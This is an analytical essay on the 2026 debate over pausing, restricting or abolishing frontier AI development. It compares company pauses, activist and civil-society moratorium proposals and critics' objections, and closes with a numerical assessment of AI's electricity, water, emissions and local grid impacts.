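Critics suspect that the companies gain from these calls. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, days before its statement in June. A warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises it, and a freeze would suit whoever is in the lead. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A pause in training would have freed some chips for customers. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter the same month he set up his own AI company, xAI.

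Caution may not be expensive. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company's shares rose on news of the November delay. Investors may have been rewarding safer behaviour, or they may have thought a six-week delay would make no difference.

Altman accepts that putting more effort into safety will require some sacrifice, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that a leading company can draw its rivals towards safer practices, because when new employees say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the companies they turned down become interested in copying it.

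Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but argues that to lead on safety, Anthropic must also lead on capability, which pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, he thinks the harm from the faster race outweighs the benefit of the better example.

AI companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them decide when a pause begins and ends, but it doesn't make their warnings false. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which doesn't sell AI models, want a far longer halt than any company does.

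### Vague triggers

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Few of the proposals specify all three.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends the halt | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Laboratories, or else governments |
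| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs | Not stated | Governments, by force if necessary |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10²⁷ operations, and very fast running | Not stated | Governments, through chips and liability |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | A coalition led by the US and China |
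| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | Frontier development, if rivals stop too | Not stated | Laboratories check one another |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Its own most capable models | OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of one model | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic |

The draft agreement is the clearest about when its restrictions would start, but it is unclear about when they would end. Scher and colleagues defend a fixed limit on compute because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a rule triggered by signs of danger may take effect too late. The companies' approach bases restrictions on what models can do, so it would stop fewer harmless projects, but it relies on tests to detect dangerous abilities in time.

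A pause without a clear end also causes problems for its supporters. Governments that hoped for a short halt would withdraw if it seemed likely to become permanent, and companies would have little reason to fund safety research if no result could ever be enough to end the pause.

### Rivals who continue

The most common objection, which Anthropic itself makes, is that a careful developer who stops will be overtaken. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but that would mostly change who leads. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap may be smaller now, since Raschka put the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. By that measure, Anthropic's six-week delay equals about half of the American lead.

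The draft agreement argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, so China has its own reasons to stop. That argument only works if China's leaders believe it, and Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough. Amodei would rather slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But a government that is trying to hold China back will find it harder to win China's trust. Amodei does welcome the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in 2026.

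Laboratories that are willing to pause still need a way to check that their rivals have paused. If every laboratory would rather pause together than win alone, as Anthropic says it would, inspection is enough, because each will stop once it can see that the others have. If some would rather win alone, the agreement also needs penalties large enough to deter them from continuing.

The proposers disagree about how well inspection would work. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a successful inspection regime, but the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Scher and colleagues consider inspection practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

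Both can be right, because how easily a training run can be detected depends on its size. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 23,000 H100s running at half speed and as much electricity as a town uses. Intelligence agencies could probably find a operation that large. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft agreement's limit, would need only about 230 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room. A stricter limit therefore gives more protection against dangerous models but is harder to enforce, and the problem gets worse as better training methods reduce the computation such models need.

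## How abolition and a moratorium differ

The laboratories and most of the researchers who want a halt expect AI development to resume one day, whereas Heinberg and Weinberg wanted it to end permanently. A comparison on five points shows that the protest group Stop AI falls between these two positions.

| | Abolition | Stop AI | Most moratoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, usually including its use | General-purpose models and most large neural networks | Training of the most capable models |
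| Duration | For good | For good | A set time, or until developers meet conditions |
| Main grounds | Damage to nature and society, domination | Extinction, mass unemployment, deepfakes | Loss of control, misuse |
| Condition for resuming | None | None | Evidence of safety, sometimes public consent |
| AI's promise | Not worth having | Not worth the risk | Great, if AI can be made safe |

Much of the remaining difference comes from how people view AI's promise. Those who expect great things from advanced AI want any halt to be temporary, so they need to say what would end it, while those who don't want advanced AI at all need no such condition.

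Most campaigners for a moratorium are hopeful about AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by laboratory staff, says AI "could help create a dramatically better future". Lord Hunt, a former British minister, wants beneficial applications to "flourish" during the halt he proposes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The doctors in BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* called self-improving general-purpose AI an existential threat but also saw "transformative potential" for medicine. Even *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits.

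Suppose a company proved that its next model would never escape control or help a terrorist, and ran it on spare hydropower. Most supporters of a moratorium would let the company go ahead. Heinberg would still have objected, because a safe model also adds to human power over nature. Weinberg fears that corporations will use AI to rule people's minds, and a model that reliably obeys its owner would serve that purpose well.

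How much people fear AI is a poor guide to how much of it they would ban. Heinberg wanted a wider ban than Yudkowsky, even though by 2025 Heinberg expected AI to deteriorate and Yudkowsky expected it to kill everyone.

### Stop AI and PauseAI

Activists founded Stop AI in 2024 in Oakland, California, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In its written proposal, the group asks governments to permanently ban AGI, which it defines as AI that is more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. The group says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

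Stop AI wants governments to destroy all general-purpose AI models, and it counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose. A permanent ban on superhuman AI could be much narrower. Stop AI would begin with models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Because better training methods would make that limit obsolete, it would then lower the cap for all neural networks to 10¹² operations and phase out anything larger. It accepts that doing this quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers that better than extinction.

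The lower cap seems to rest on a mistake. Stop AI compares it to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPS, or 80 trillion operations a second. But the cap limits the total number of operations over the whole of training, so Watson's hardware would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second.

Stop AI mainly argues that no experiment could ever show that an AGI will stay safe forever. Under this standard, no discovery could ever justify lifting the ban. No technology meets the standard, since engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, though Stop AI could reply that a bridge collapse wouldn't kill everyone. Apart from the danger, the group also believes that human thought should always remain "at the forefront of intelligence", which brings it close to the abolitionists.

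Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur who feared that AI might soon cause human extinction, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI (2024) proposes a moratorium rather than abolition, halting the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group thinks the United States, or even California, could begin alone. But it doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while others continue, so it wants a global pause, with an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

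Democratic control is a separate condition from safety, because a perfectly safe model controlled by a single billionaire would not meet it. The condition has helped PauseAI find allies who care more about power than about extinction. In August 2026 it joined the campaign group WeMove Europe in a petition to the European Union, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026). The petition asks for a temporary pause on dangerous systems, stronger data protection and "AI as a common good", meaning AI developed for human flourishing rather than investors' profit. Weinberg could hardly support a petition that calls for developing AI, even as a common good.

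### The civil-society call of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 a larger group of organisations made a stricter demand, reported in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signers work on issues including digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment. One of them, a Nigerian press-freedom group, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

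The signers argue that the companies have now admitted that AI is advancing faster than its safeguards, yet speed up development again after each warning. They don't think a few private companies should decide how much danger the public accepts. They mention experts' warnings of an existential threat, but most of the harms they list are already happening: fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth.

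They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and to start negotiating a binding treaty. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling it, and investors to pause their funding, disclose their exposure and press the companies they own to stop. The demand on investors is unusual and rather practical, because frontier training is expensive and a pension fund can act without waiting for a treaty.

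The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- independent experts assess advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and certify that people can contain them and shut them down;
- companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, and executives can face criminal charges;
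- governments prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that could improve itself faster than people can contain it;
- strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Under the condition about uncontrollable systems, governments would have to permanently ban some kinds of AI before lifting the moratorium on the rest. The civil-society groups' call also covers deployment. It would take frontier models off the market until they were certified, while Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models.

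How much this would remove depends on a vague definition. The signers define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm, but they give no compute threshold or other test for which models qualify. Depending on how strict the regulator is, the definition could cover the chatbots that more than a billion people use or only a few hacking agents.

### Six test cases

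The table applies these demands to particular systems. For comparison, it includes the approach of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants to ban certain uses of AI instead of models. Its *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* proposes, for example, banning the use of AI to deny health insurance claims.

| | Abolition | Stop AI | PauseAI | Civil-society call | AI Now |
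|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Ends | Small ones stay | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Protein-structure model | Ends | Ends | Stays | Probably stays | Stays |
| Tutoring chatbot | Ends | Ends | Stays | Depends on the model behind it | Stays, but can't replace public school teachers |
| Open-weight model already downloaded | Illegal | Illegal if large | Stays | Unclear | Stays |
| System that scores welfare claims | Ends | Ends if bias makes it harmful on balance | Stays | Probably stays | Ends |
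| Next frontier training run | Never | Never | Stops for now | Stops for now | Goes on |

Stop AI's low cap covers only neural networks, so a spam filter that just counts suspicious words would still be allowed. Training a simple network takes about six operations per weight for each example, so a network with 100,000 weights could learn from about 1.7 million emails before reaching the cap. That might be enough for a small firm, but a big email provider handles far more in a day.

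Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, three billion times Stop AI's low cap, which would therefore prohibit it. A moratorium could also unintentionally restrict such models. ESM3, a 2024 model that can design new proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations, which is at the draft agreement's ceiling. A model that designs useful proteins might also design toxins. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for other AI.

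A public database already holds more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, and biologists could use it for decades after abolition without running any AI.

Stop AI would shut down the tutoring chatbot, both because the model behind it is probably better than GPT-4 and because the group wants to ban all AI-generated text. A small program that picks the next exercise from a list written by teachers could still be used. Under PauseAI's proposal, the chatbot could keep running, but its makers could not replace the model with a stronger one.

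A ban on large training runs need not cover copies of open-weight models that people already have, though those people could still cheaply adjust the weights for new purposes. Abolition and Stop AI's proposal would make it a crime to keep the file, so governments would have to search for it on private computers. Some critics of the industry would oppose this. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital-rights group Fight for the Future demands strict regulation that does not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

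A moratorium does least for people already harmed by AI systems like the Dutch welfare model. That model was small and simple, so a halt to frontier training would have left it running. Abolition would have stopped it, as would AI Now's rule against ranking people by predicted characteristics. Stop AI would ban such a system only if the harm from its bias outweighed its benefits, and someone would have to measure both for each use.

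### From the DAIR reply to Bregman

The welfare system helps explain why critics of present harms and people who fear extinction have often distrusted one another. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. The title refers to the idea that these models string words together by probability without understanding them. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru of the DAIR Institute, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors of the paper publicly rejected the letter.

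In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They agreed with some proposals in the letter calling for an AI pause, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals.

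They also objected to the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, which they called *longtermist* in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes. Longtermists give great moral weight to the very distant future, and Gebru and colleagues associated them with hopes of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, told Reuters that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

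One part of this complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, can be tested. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe but no less about bias or misinformation. This is fairly good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time, which may matter more.

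The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the opposite complaint in 2026. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* he accuses the left, his own side, of denying AI's power as the right once denied climate change. He names Gebru, Bender and the linguist Noam Chomsky. He writes that sceptics first said models only imitate, then that no serious business used them, then that the whole industry was a bubble. He relies heavily on METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can finish, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026.

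Bregman says that AI's capabilities now double every three months. His own figures average out to a doubling every four to five months, which is still extremely fast. He is right that the sceptics underestimated the technology. "Imagined" was already a poor word for powerful AI in 2023 and looks much worse now.

But Gebru and colleagues' point about responsibility doesn't depend on AI being weak. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for an operation is just as responsible whether the model it uses is highly capable or weak. Bregman also treats the wish to shut AI down as another form of denial, although most supporters of a moratorium want one because they think AI is, or will soon be, extremely powerful.

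Bregman rejects a moratorium because it "doesn't work". He argues that if California stops data centres, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi. This is a strong objection to local bans but not to a global one. Bregman wants treaties like those that limited nuclear weapons, and he points out that democratic countries control important parts of the chip supply, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. A moratorium would also use treaties and control of the chip supply. He differs from its supporters mainly because he wants Europe to build much more AI and to share the wealth it creates with everyone.

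His description of the left is also becoming outdated. The 60 groups that called for a moratorium took the existential threat seriously, and the next day one human rights organisation published an article headlined *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. In 2023, that headline would have been more typical of the Future of Life Institute than of a human rights group.

### Pueyo's attempt to join the two

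Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, tried to combine these concerns several years before the quarrel. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagines that researchers have solved the technical side of alignment, so that superintelligent machines pursue exactly the goals that a lightly regulated market rewards. He argues that this could still be disastrous for nearly everyone.

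His reasoning starts with the money that firms keep to reinvest. In simplified form,

retained earnings = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is the value of what firms produce, w the wage, L the amount of labour, K the capital, i the return that investors receive on it, δ the rate at which it wears out, and g taxes. Firms that keep more grow faster and displace the others. Apart from wear, everything subtracted on the right is money that goes to people or their governments.

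Suppose a firm produces 100, pays 50 in wages, 10 to investors and 10 in tax, and loses 10 to wear on its equipment. It keeps 20. A rival with the same output and tax replaces its staff with machines and pays its investors nothing. Its wear rises to 30, but it keeps 60, so it can invest three times as much. Pueyo argues that if this continues for long enough, wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing, and firms mostly sell to one another, while the economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

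Bregman fears that the owners of AI will stop needing everybody else. Pueyo adds that firms may stop needing owners, since firms that pay no dividends would outcompete those that do. He finds some hope in this, because the rich would then have a selfish reason to help change the system.

He wants degrowth. Firms would publish a "common good balance sheet" of their social and environmental performance, which could include a measure of how dangerous their software is. Customers and governments could then favour the firms that do better. He expects weaker competition to slow AI down and make it easier to manage. He shares many of Heinberg's premises but does not call for abolition, and would let people decide democratically how much AI there should be.

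The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that competition outweighs every other force. Shareholders can replace managers who refuse to pay them, and governments can tax unwilling firms. Pueyo answers that global markets are making such control harder. If so, his remedy has the same problem, because other countries could outcompete one that chose degrowth, just as other laboratories can overtake one that pauses alone. His proposal therefore needs international agreement at least as much as PauseAI's does, and on a far broader subject.

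His thought experiment still gives each camp a reason to listen to the other. Even perfect alignment would not protect workers if the AI were aligned with the wrong thing, and fairer ownership would help little if nobody could control the AI. Basing a movement on degrowth would probably shrink it, though, since many supporters of a moratorium want the growth and medicines that safe AI might bring.

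### Whether a coalition can hold

Broad alliances already exist. Steve Bannon and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, both signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen and PauseAI.

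Cooperation beyond signatures is less common. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four open letters from the second half of 2026, one of which his own organisation had helped produce. All four supported independent oversight of AI, but their organisers had worked separately and few people had signed more than one. None of the letters called for a moratorium, so they are only indirect evidence about a movement to stop AI.

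People with different long-term goals can still agree on a practical decision if they leave their deeper reasons out of it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". In the table of six cases, every group that wants to halt development would stop the next frontier training run. They agree on very little else, so a coalition that also tried to decide what to do about tutoring chatbots or open-weight models would probably split.

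Stop AI especially needs partners. It hopes to mobilise 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, because the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that peaceful movements of that size nearly always succeeded. Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, so the figure may not apply to banning a technology. Stop AI is also unlikely to find 12 million Americans who want to destroy every model as good as GPT-4, because so many Americans use such models.

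Vague wording can attract members, but they may later discover that they meant different things. In a comment on Hunt's article, a reader thought they were agreeing with him that all future AI features need a moratorium, but Hunt had proposed one only for superintelligence.

A ban on "frontier AI" could lose supporters once a regulator had to decide which chatbots it covered, as American Prohibition did when Congress defined its terms. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and some of its supporters expected to keep beer and light wine. In 1919 Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which ruled out both. Resentment of the strict limit was one of several reasons Americans repealed the amendment in 1933.

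The conflict between the two positions would be hardest to manage if the moratorium worked. Suppose that after ten years most alignment researchers agreed they could build superintelligence safely. PauseAI would have to consider letting them, while Stop AI and the abolitionists would fight to keep the ban. Both sides already know this, so they have reason to argue over the exit conditions from the start, with abolitionists pushing for impossible conditions and the researchers for achievable ones. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it every few years would let them postpone that argument, but it would also give AI companies a regular opportunity to end the halt.

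## Evidence on energy, water and climate

Heinberg and Weinberg both argued that AI worsens the environmental crisis, and this part of their case is the easiest to check with numbers. But most published figures cover data centres, which run email, online banking and video streaming as well as AI. Many are also projections, though people often quote them as measurements.

### Data centres and AI's share

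The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, published its latest estimates in *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026). The United Nations University study that Weinberg cites is *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026). Both report energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power nearly 100,000 American homes for a year.

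| | 2025, estimated | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres (IEA) | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| All data centres (Aczel and colleagues) | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Data centres built mainly for AI (IEA) | roughly 150 TWh | 465 TWh |
| AI work alone (Aczel and colleagues) | 93 TWh | 378 TWh |

Even the 2025 figures are estimates. Few companies publish their consumption, so the IEA works mainly from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the total, and the IEA had to infer Amazon's share from the company's water use. The estimates for AI differ partly because the IEA counts whole buildings, while Aczel and colleagues count only the AI work.

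The growth in data centres' electricity use is clearer than the total. The IEA estimates that use rose 17% in 2025 at all data centres and 50% at those built for AI. It still expects all data centres to account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030.

### Training and daily use

Aczel and colleagues estimate that daily use takes 80–90% of AI's energy. Training GPT-4 probably took 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. ChatGPT answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.42 watt-hours each, two months of answers use about as much electricity as training GPT-4 did.

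Halting training alone might still save more than these figures suggest, because companies build many new data centres for models that don't exist yet.

At that rate, a year of ChatGPT prompts uses about 0.38 TWh, less than half a percent of the 93 TWh that AI supposedly used in 2025. Either nearly all of AI's electricity goes to other things, such as video, agents and other companies' models, or some of these estimates are badly wrong. AI companies could settle the question by publishing their electricity use.

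AI tasks vary enormously in how much energy they use. The IEA roughly estimates that the chips alone use about 0.05 watt-hours for a short answer from a medium-sized model and about 50 watt-hours for an agent that reasons at length. According to Aczel and colleagues, a long, high-resolution video clip can take more than 415 watt-hours. Their figures imply that checking one email for spam takes about 0.002 watt-hours, so a billion spam checks use as much electricity as fewer than 5,000 such clips. Energy use is therefore a reason to limit video generators and perhaps agents, but almost no reason to abolish spam filters.

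### Emissions in 2030

The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. If data centres use 945 TWh, they will account for 2.8% of that total. If AI accounts for 40% of data centre use, as Aczel and colleagues assume, it will use 378 TWh, or 1.1% of the world's electricity. The share would be 1.4% based on the IEA's figure for AI data centres.

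The emissions depend on how power companies generate the electricity. Switzerland relies on hydroelectric and nuclear power, while Indonesia burns a lot of coal. The table applies Aczel and colleagues' estimates of each country's carbon footprint to the 2030 projections.

| Power mix | CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | AI alone | All data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 37 g | 14 million tonnes | 35 million tonnes |
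| World average today | 422 g | 160 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes |
| Indonesia | 684 g | 259 million tonnes | 646 million tonnes |

The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from energy. AI's share would be about 0.04% with Switzerland's electricity mix and about 0.7% with Indonesia's.

The figure of 399 million tonnes, which the university publicised widely, assumes that electricity in 2030 will be as dirty as it is now. That is probably too pessimistic, because the IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to supply about half the world's electricity by then, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *IEA 2026 electricity report*. The IEA projects that all data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

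Averages can also understate AI's emissions. If a data centre buys the whole output of an old nuclear plant, the homes that used to get that power need another source. If that source is gas, total emissions rise as much as if the data centre had burned the gas itself. Technology companies sign about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power, but such a contract cuts emissions only if it leads to new renewable generation that nobody would have built otherwise.

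### The figure of 1,050 terawatt-hours

Campaigners often cite a much higher number. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* credits "MIT researchers" with an estimate that data centres will use nearly 1,050 TWh in 2026. *Explained*, a January 2025 article by MIT's news office, gives this number without a source and prints the unit as "terawatts" rather than terawatt-hours.

The source is almost certainly the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024. It estimated consumption of 460 TWh in 2022, the figure MIT News gives, and a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800 TWh. MIT News seems to have presented the top of the range as the expected value. The range also included cryptocurrencies, as the headline of TechYes' *AI and crypto mining are driving up data centers' energy use* suggests. The IEA expected cryptocurrencies to use around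 160 TWh in 2026.

If data centres' electricity use grows by 17% again this year, it will reach about 570 TWh. Cryptocurrencies explain about a third of the gap between that and 1,050 TWh, and most of the rest comes from using the highest case of an old forecast. A later article in the same MIT News series, by Adam Zewe, cites the IEA's projection of 945 TWh for 2030. That projection and the 1,050 TWh figure can't both be right unless consumption falls over the next four years.

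### Water and electronic waste

Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of data centres at 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, including about 900 billion for AI, and project 9.3 trillion for all data centres in 2030. These totals cover the water used to generate the data centres' electricity, about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. They include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, most of which would continue if every data centre closed. MIT News quotes an estimate that cooling the computers takes perhaps another 2 litres per kilowatt-hour.

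The study compares the 2030 total with the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is based on only 20 litres per person a day. The projected footprint equals about 0.2% of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide each year, which is about 4,000 trillion litres and goes mostly to farming.

A world total is not very informative because water shortages are local. A Microsoft data centre at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres in 2021, during a drought, although earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million. That is only as much as about 1,800 Dutch people use at home in a year, but local farmers had planned around the earlier estimates and have opposed the site since.

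Low-carbon power can make the water problem worse. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint by 72% on average, but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100.

Electronic waste from AI could reach 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, at the upper end of one projection. That would be about 3% of the 82 million tonnes that the UN expects from all electronics that year. Peng Wang and colleagues calculated in 2024 that longer use, reuse and recycling could cut the waste from generative AI by 16% to 86%. The range is wide because the result depends on what companies do with their old servers.

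### Ireland and the local costs

Ireland is the best-documented case of local strain. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, more than all its urban households. The grid operator, EirGrid, responded by pausing new data-centre connections around Dublin until 2028.

These meter readings are weak evidence about AI, because most of the growth came before ChatGPT, when the data centres mainly stored files and ran websites. Abolishing AI in 2015 would hardly have changed that growth. The Irish case does show how quickly a cluster of data centres can outgrow a grid, and AI is now causing the same kind of growth elsewhere.

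Data centres can push household bills up or down. Suppose a region's grid costs $100 million a year and delivers 10 TWh, or 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre that uses 2 TWh of spare capacity lowers this to 0.83 cents. If it also needs new lines costing $50 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the charge rises to 1.25 cents.

PJM, a grid that serves about 65 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres raised the cost of the 2025–26 auction by $9.3 billion, to $14.7 billion. The increase is over $140 for each person on the grid, though businesses pay part of it. A regulator could reduce what other customers pay by charging data centres for the capacity they need.

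Some developers are building their own gas plants rather than wait years for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building by early 2026. Waging Nonviolence points to three gas-fired plants for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. In Virginia, the owners of the coal-fired Clover Power Station have postponed its closure to 2045 as demand grows. A plant that opens or stays open for AI could burn fuel for decades, even if the AI boom ends. People living nearby breathe its fumes regardless of AI's share of world emissions.

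### Whether AI cuts emissions elsewhere

Defenders of AI reply that it will save more energy than it uses. The IEA calculates that well-documented uses, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035. That is 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, and nearly four times what all data centres are likely to use in 2030.

The IEA says this potential saving depends on people overcoming the barriers to using AI this way. Companies currently lack digital skills, useful data and equipment that software can control. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes how the savings lag behind AI's energy demand.

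Some savings from AI are already measurable. Google reported in 2016 that a system from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. In 2023, American Airlines pilots flew 70 test flights using AI predictions to avoid air where climate-warming vapour trails form. The flights reduced the total length of the trails by 54% but burned 2% more fuel. The companies involved measured both results, and nobody has added up the savings from such projects worldwide.

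Independent trials can give less favorable results. Alec Brandon and colleagues (2022) installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen homes and tracked their energy use for 18 months. They found no significant effect, although engineers' models had predicted savings, largely because people kept overriding the settings.

AI could also increase energy use by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which is the closest thing to a measurement of Heinberg's accelerator. Given a possible saving of 3%, AI's total effect could be to raise or lower demand. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract more fuel, and energy savings in factories don't cancel out that extraction.

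### Cheaper computation

Efficiency alone is unlikely to stop AI's electricity use from rising. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold gain applied across the industry, these data centres did the equivalent of 15 times as much work as the year before. The number of users only tripled, so most of the increase probably came from heavier tasks.

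This fits the Jevons paradox, which Heinberg relied on. Companies can afford to let an agent work all night only because each step has become cheap. But this doesn't prove that efficiency caused all the growth. Models also became more useful, so people would have wanted more of them even at the old price.

### A ban, a cap or a price

The climate evidence does not support abolition. AI will probably use between 1% and 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2030, and most of its emissions come from power stations, which governments can clean up without banning AI. Evans (2026), summarising the agency's latest energy outlook in *IEA*, reports that cooling will drive 40% of the growth in the useful energy people consume over the next decade, yet hardly anyone wants to abolish air conditioning. An abolitionist could answer that cooling saves lives, unlike most AI videos. That is a reasonable argument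 against some kinds of AI, but not against all of them. Abolition would also end narrow AI, which accounts for many of the uses that save energy.

Kaveh Madani, who led the United Nations University study, rejects reading it as an argument for abolishing AI. In the press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), he says the study is "not a case against artificial intelligence". He wants companies to use AI responsibly, and the release calls for limits on features of AI outputs such as length and resolution.

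A carbon price would make AI cleaner without making it much smaller. One kilowatt of computing equipment running all year on average electricity causes about 3.7 tonnes of emissions. At $100 a tonne, the owner would pay $370 a year, less than 1% of the $40,000 to $50,000 it costs to build a kilowatt of advanced AI data centre. Few companies would cancel a project over that. But the carbon price would add about 4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, which could well lead them to choose wind or solar power over gas. A carbon price would need support from rules that make data centres pay for *new* clean power and for their own grid connections, and that account for their water and land use.

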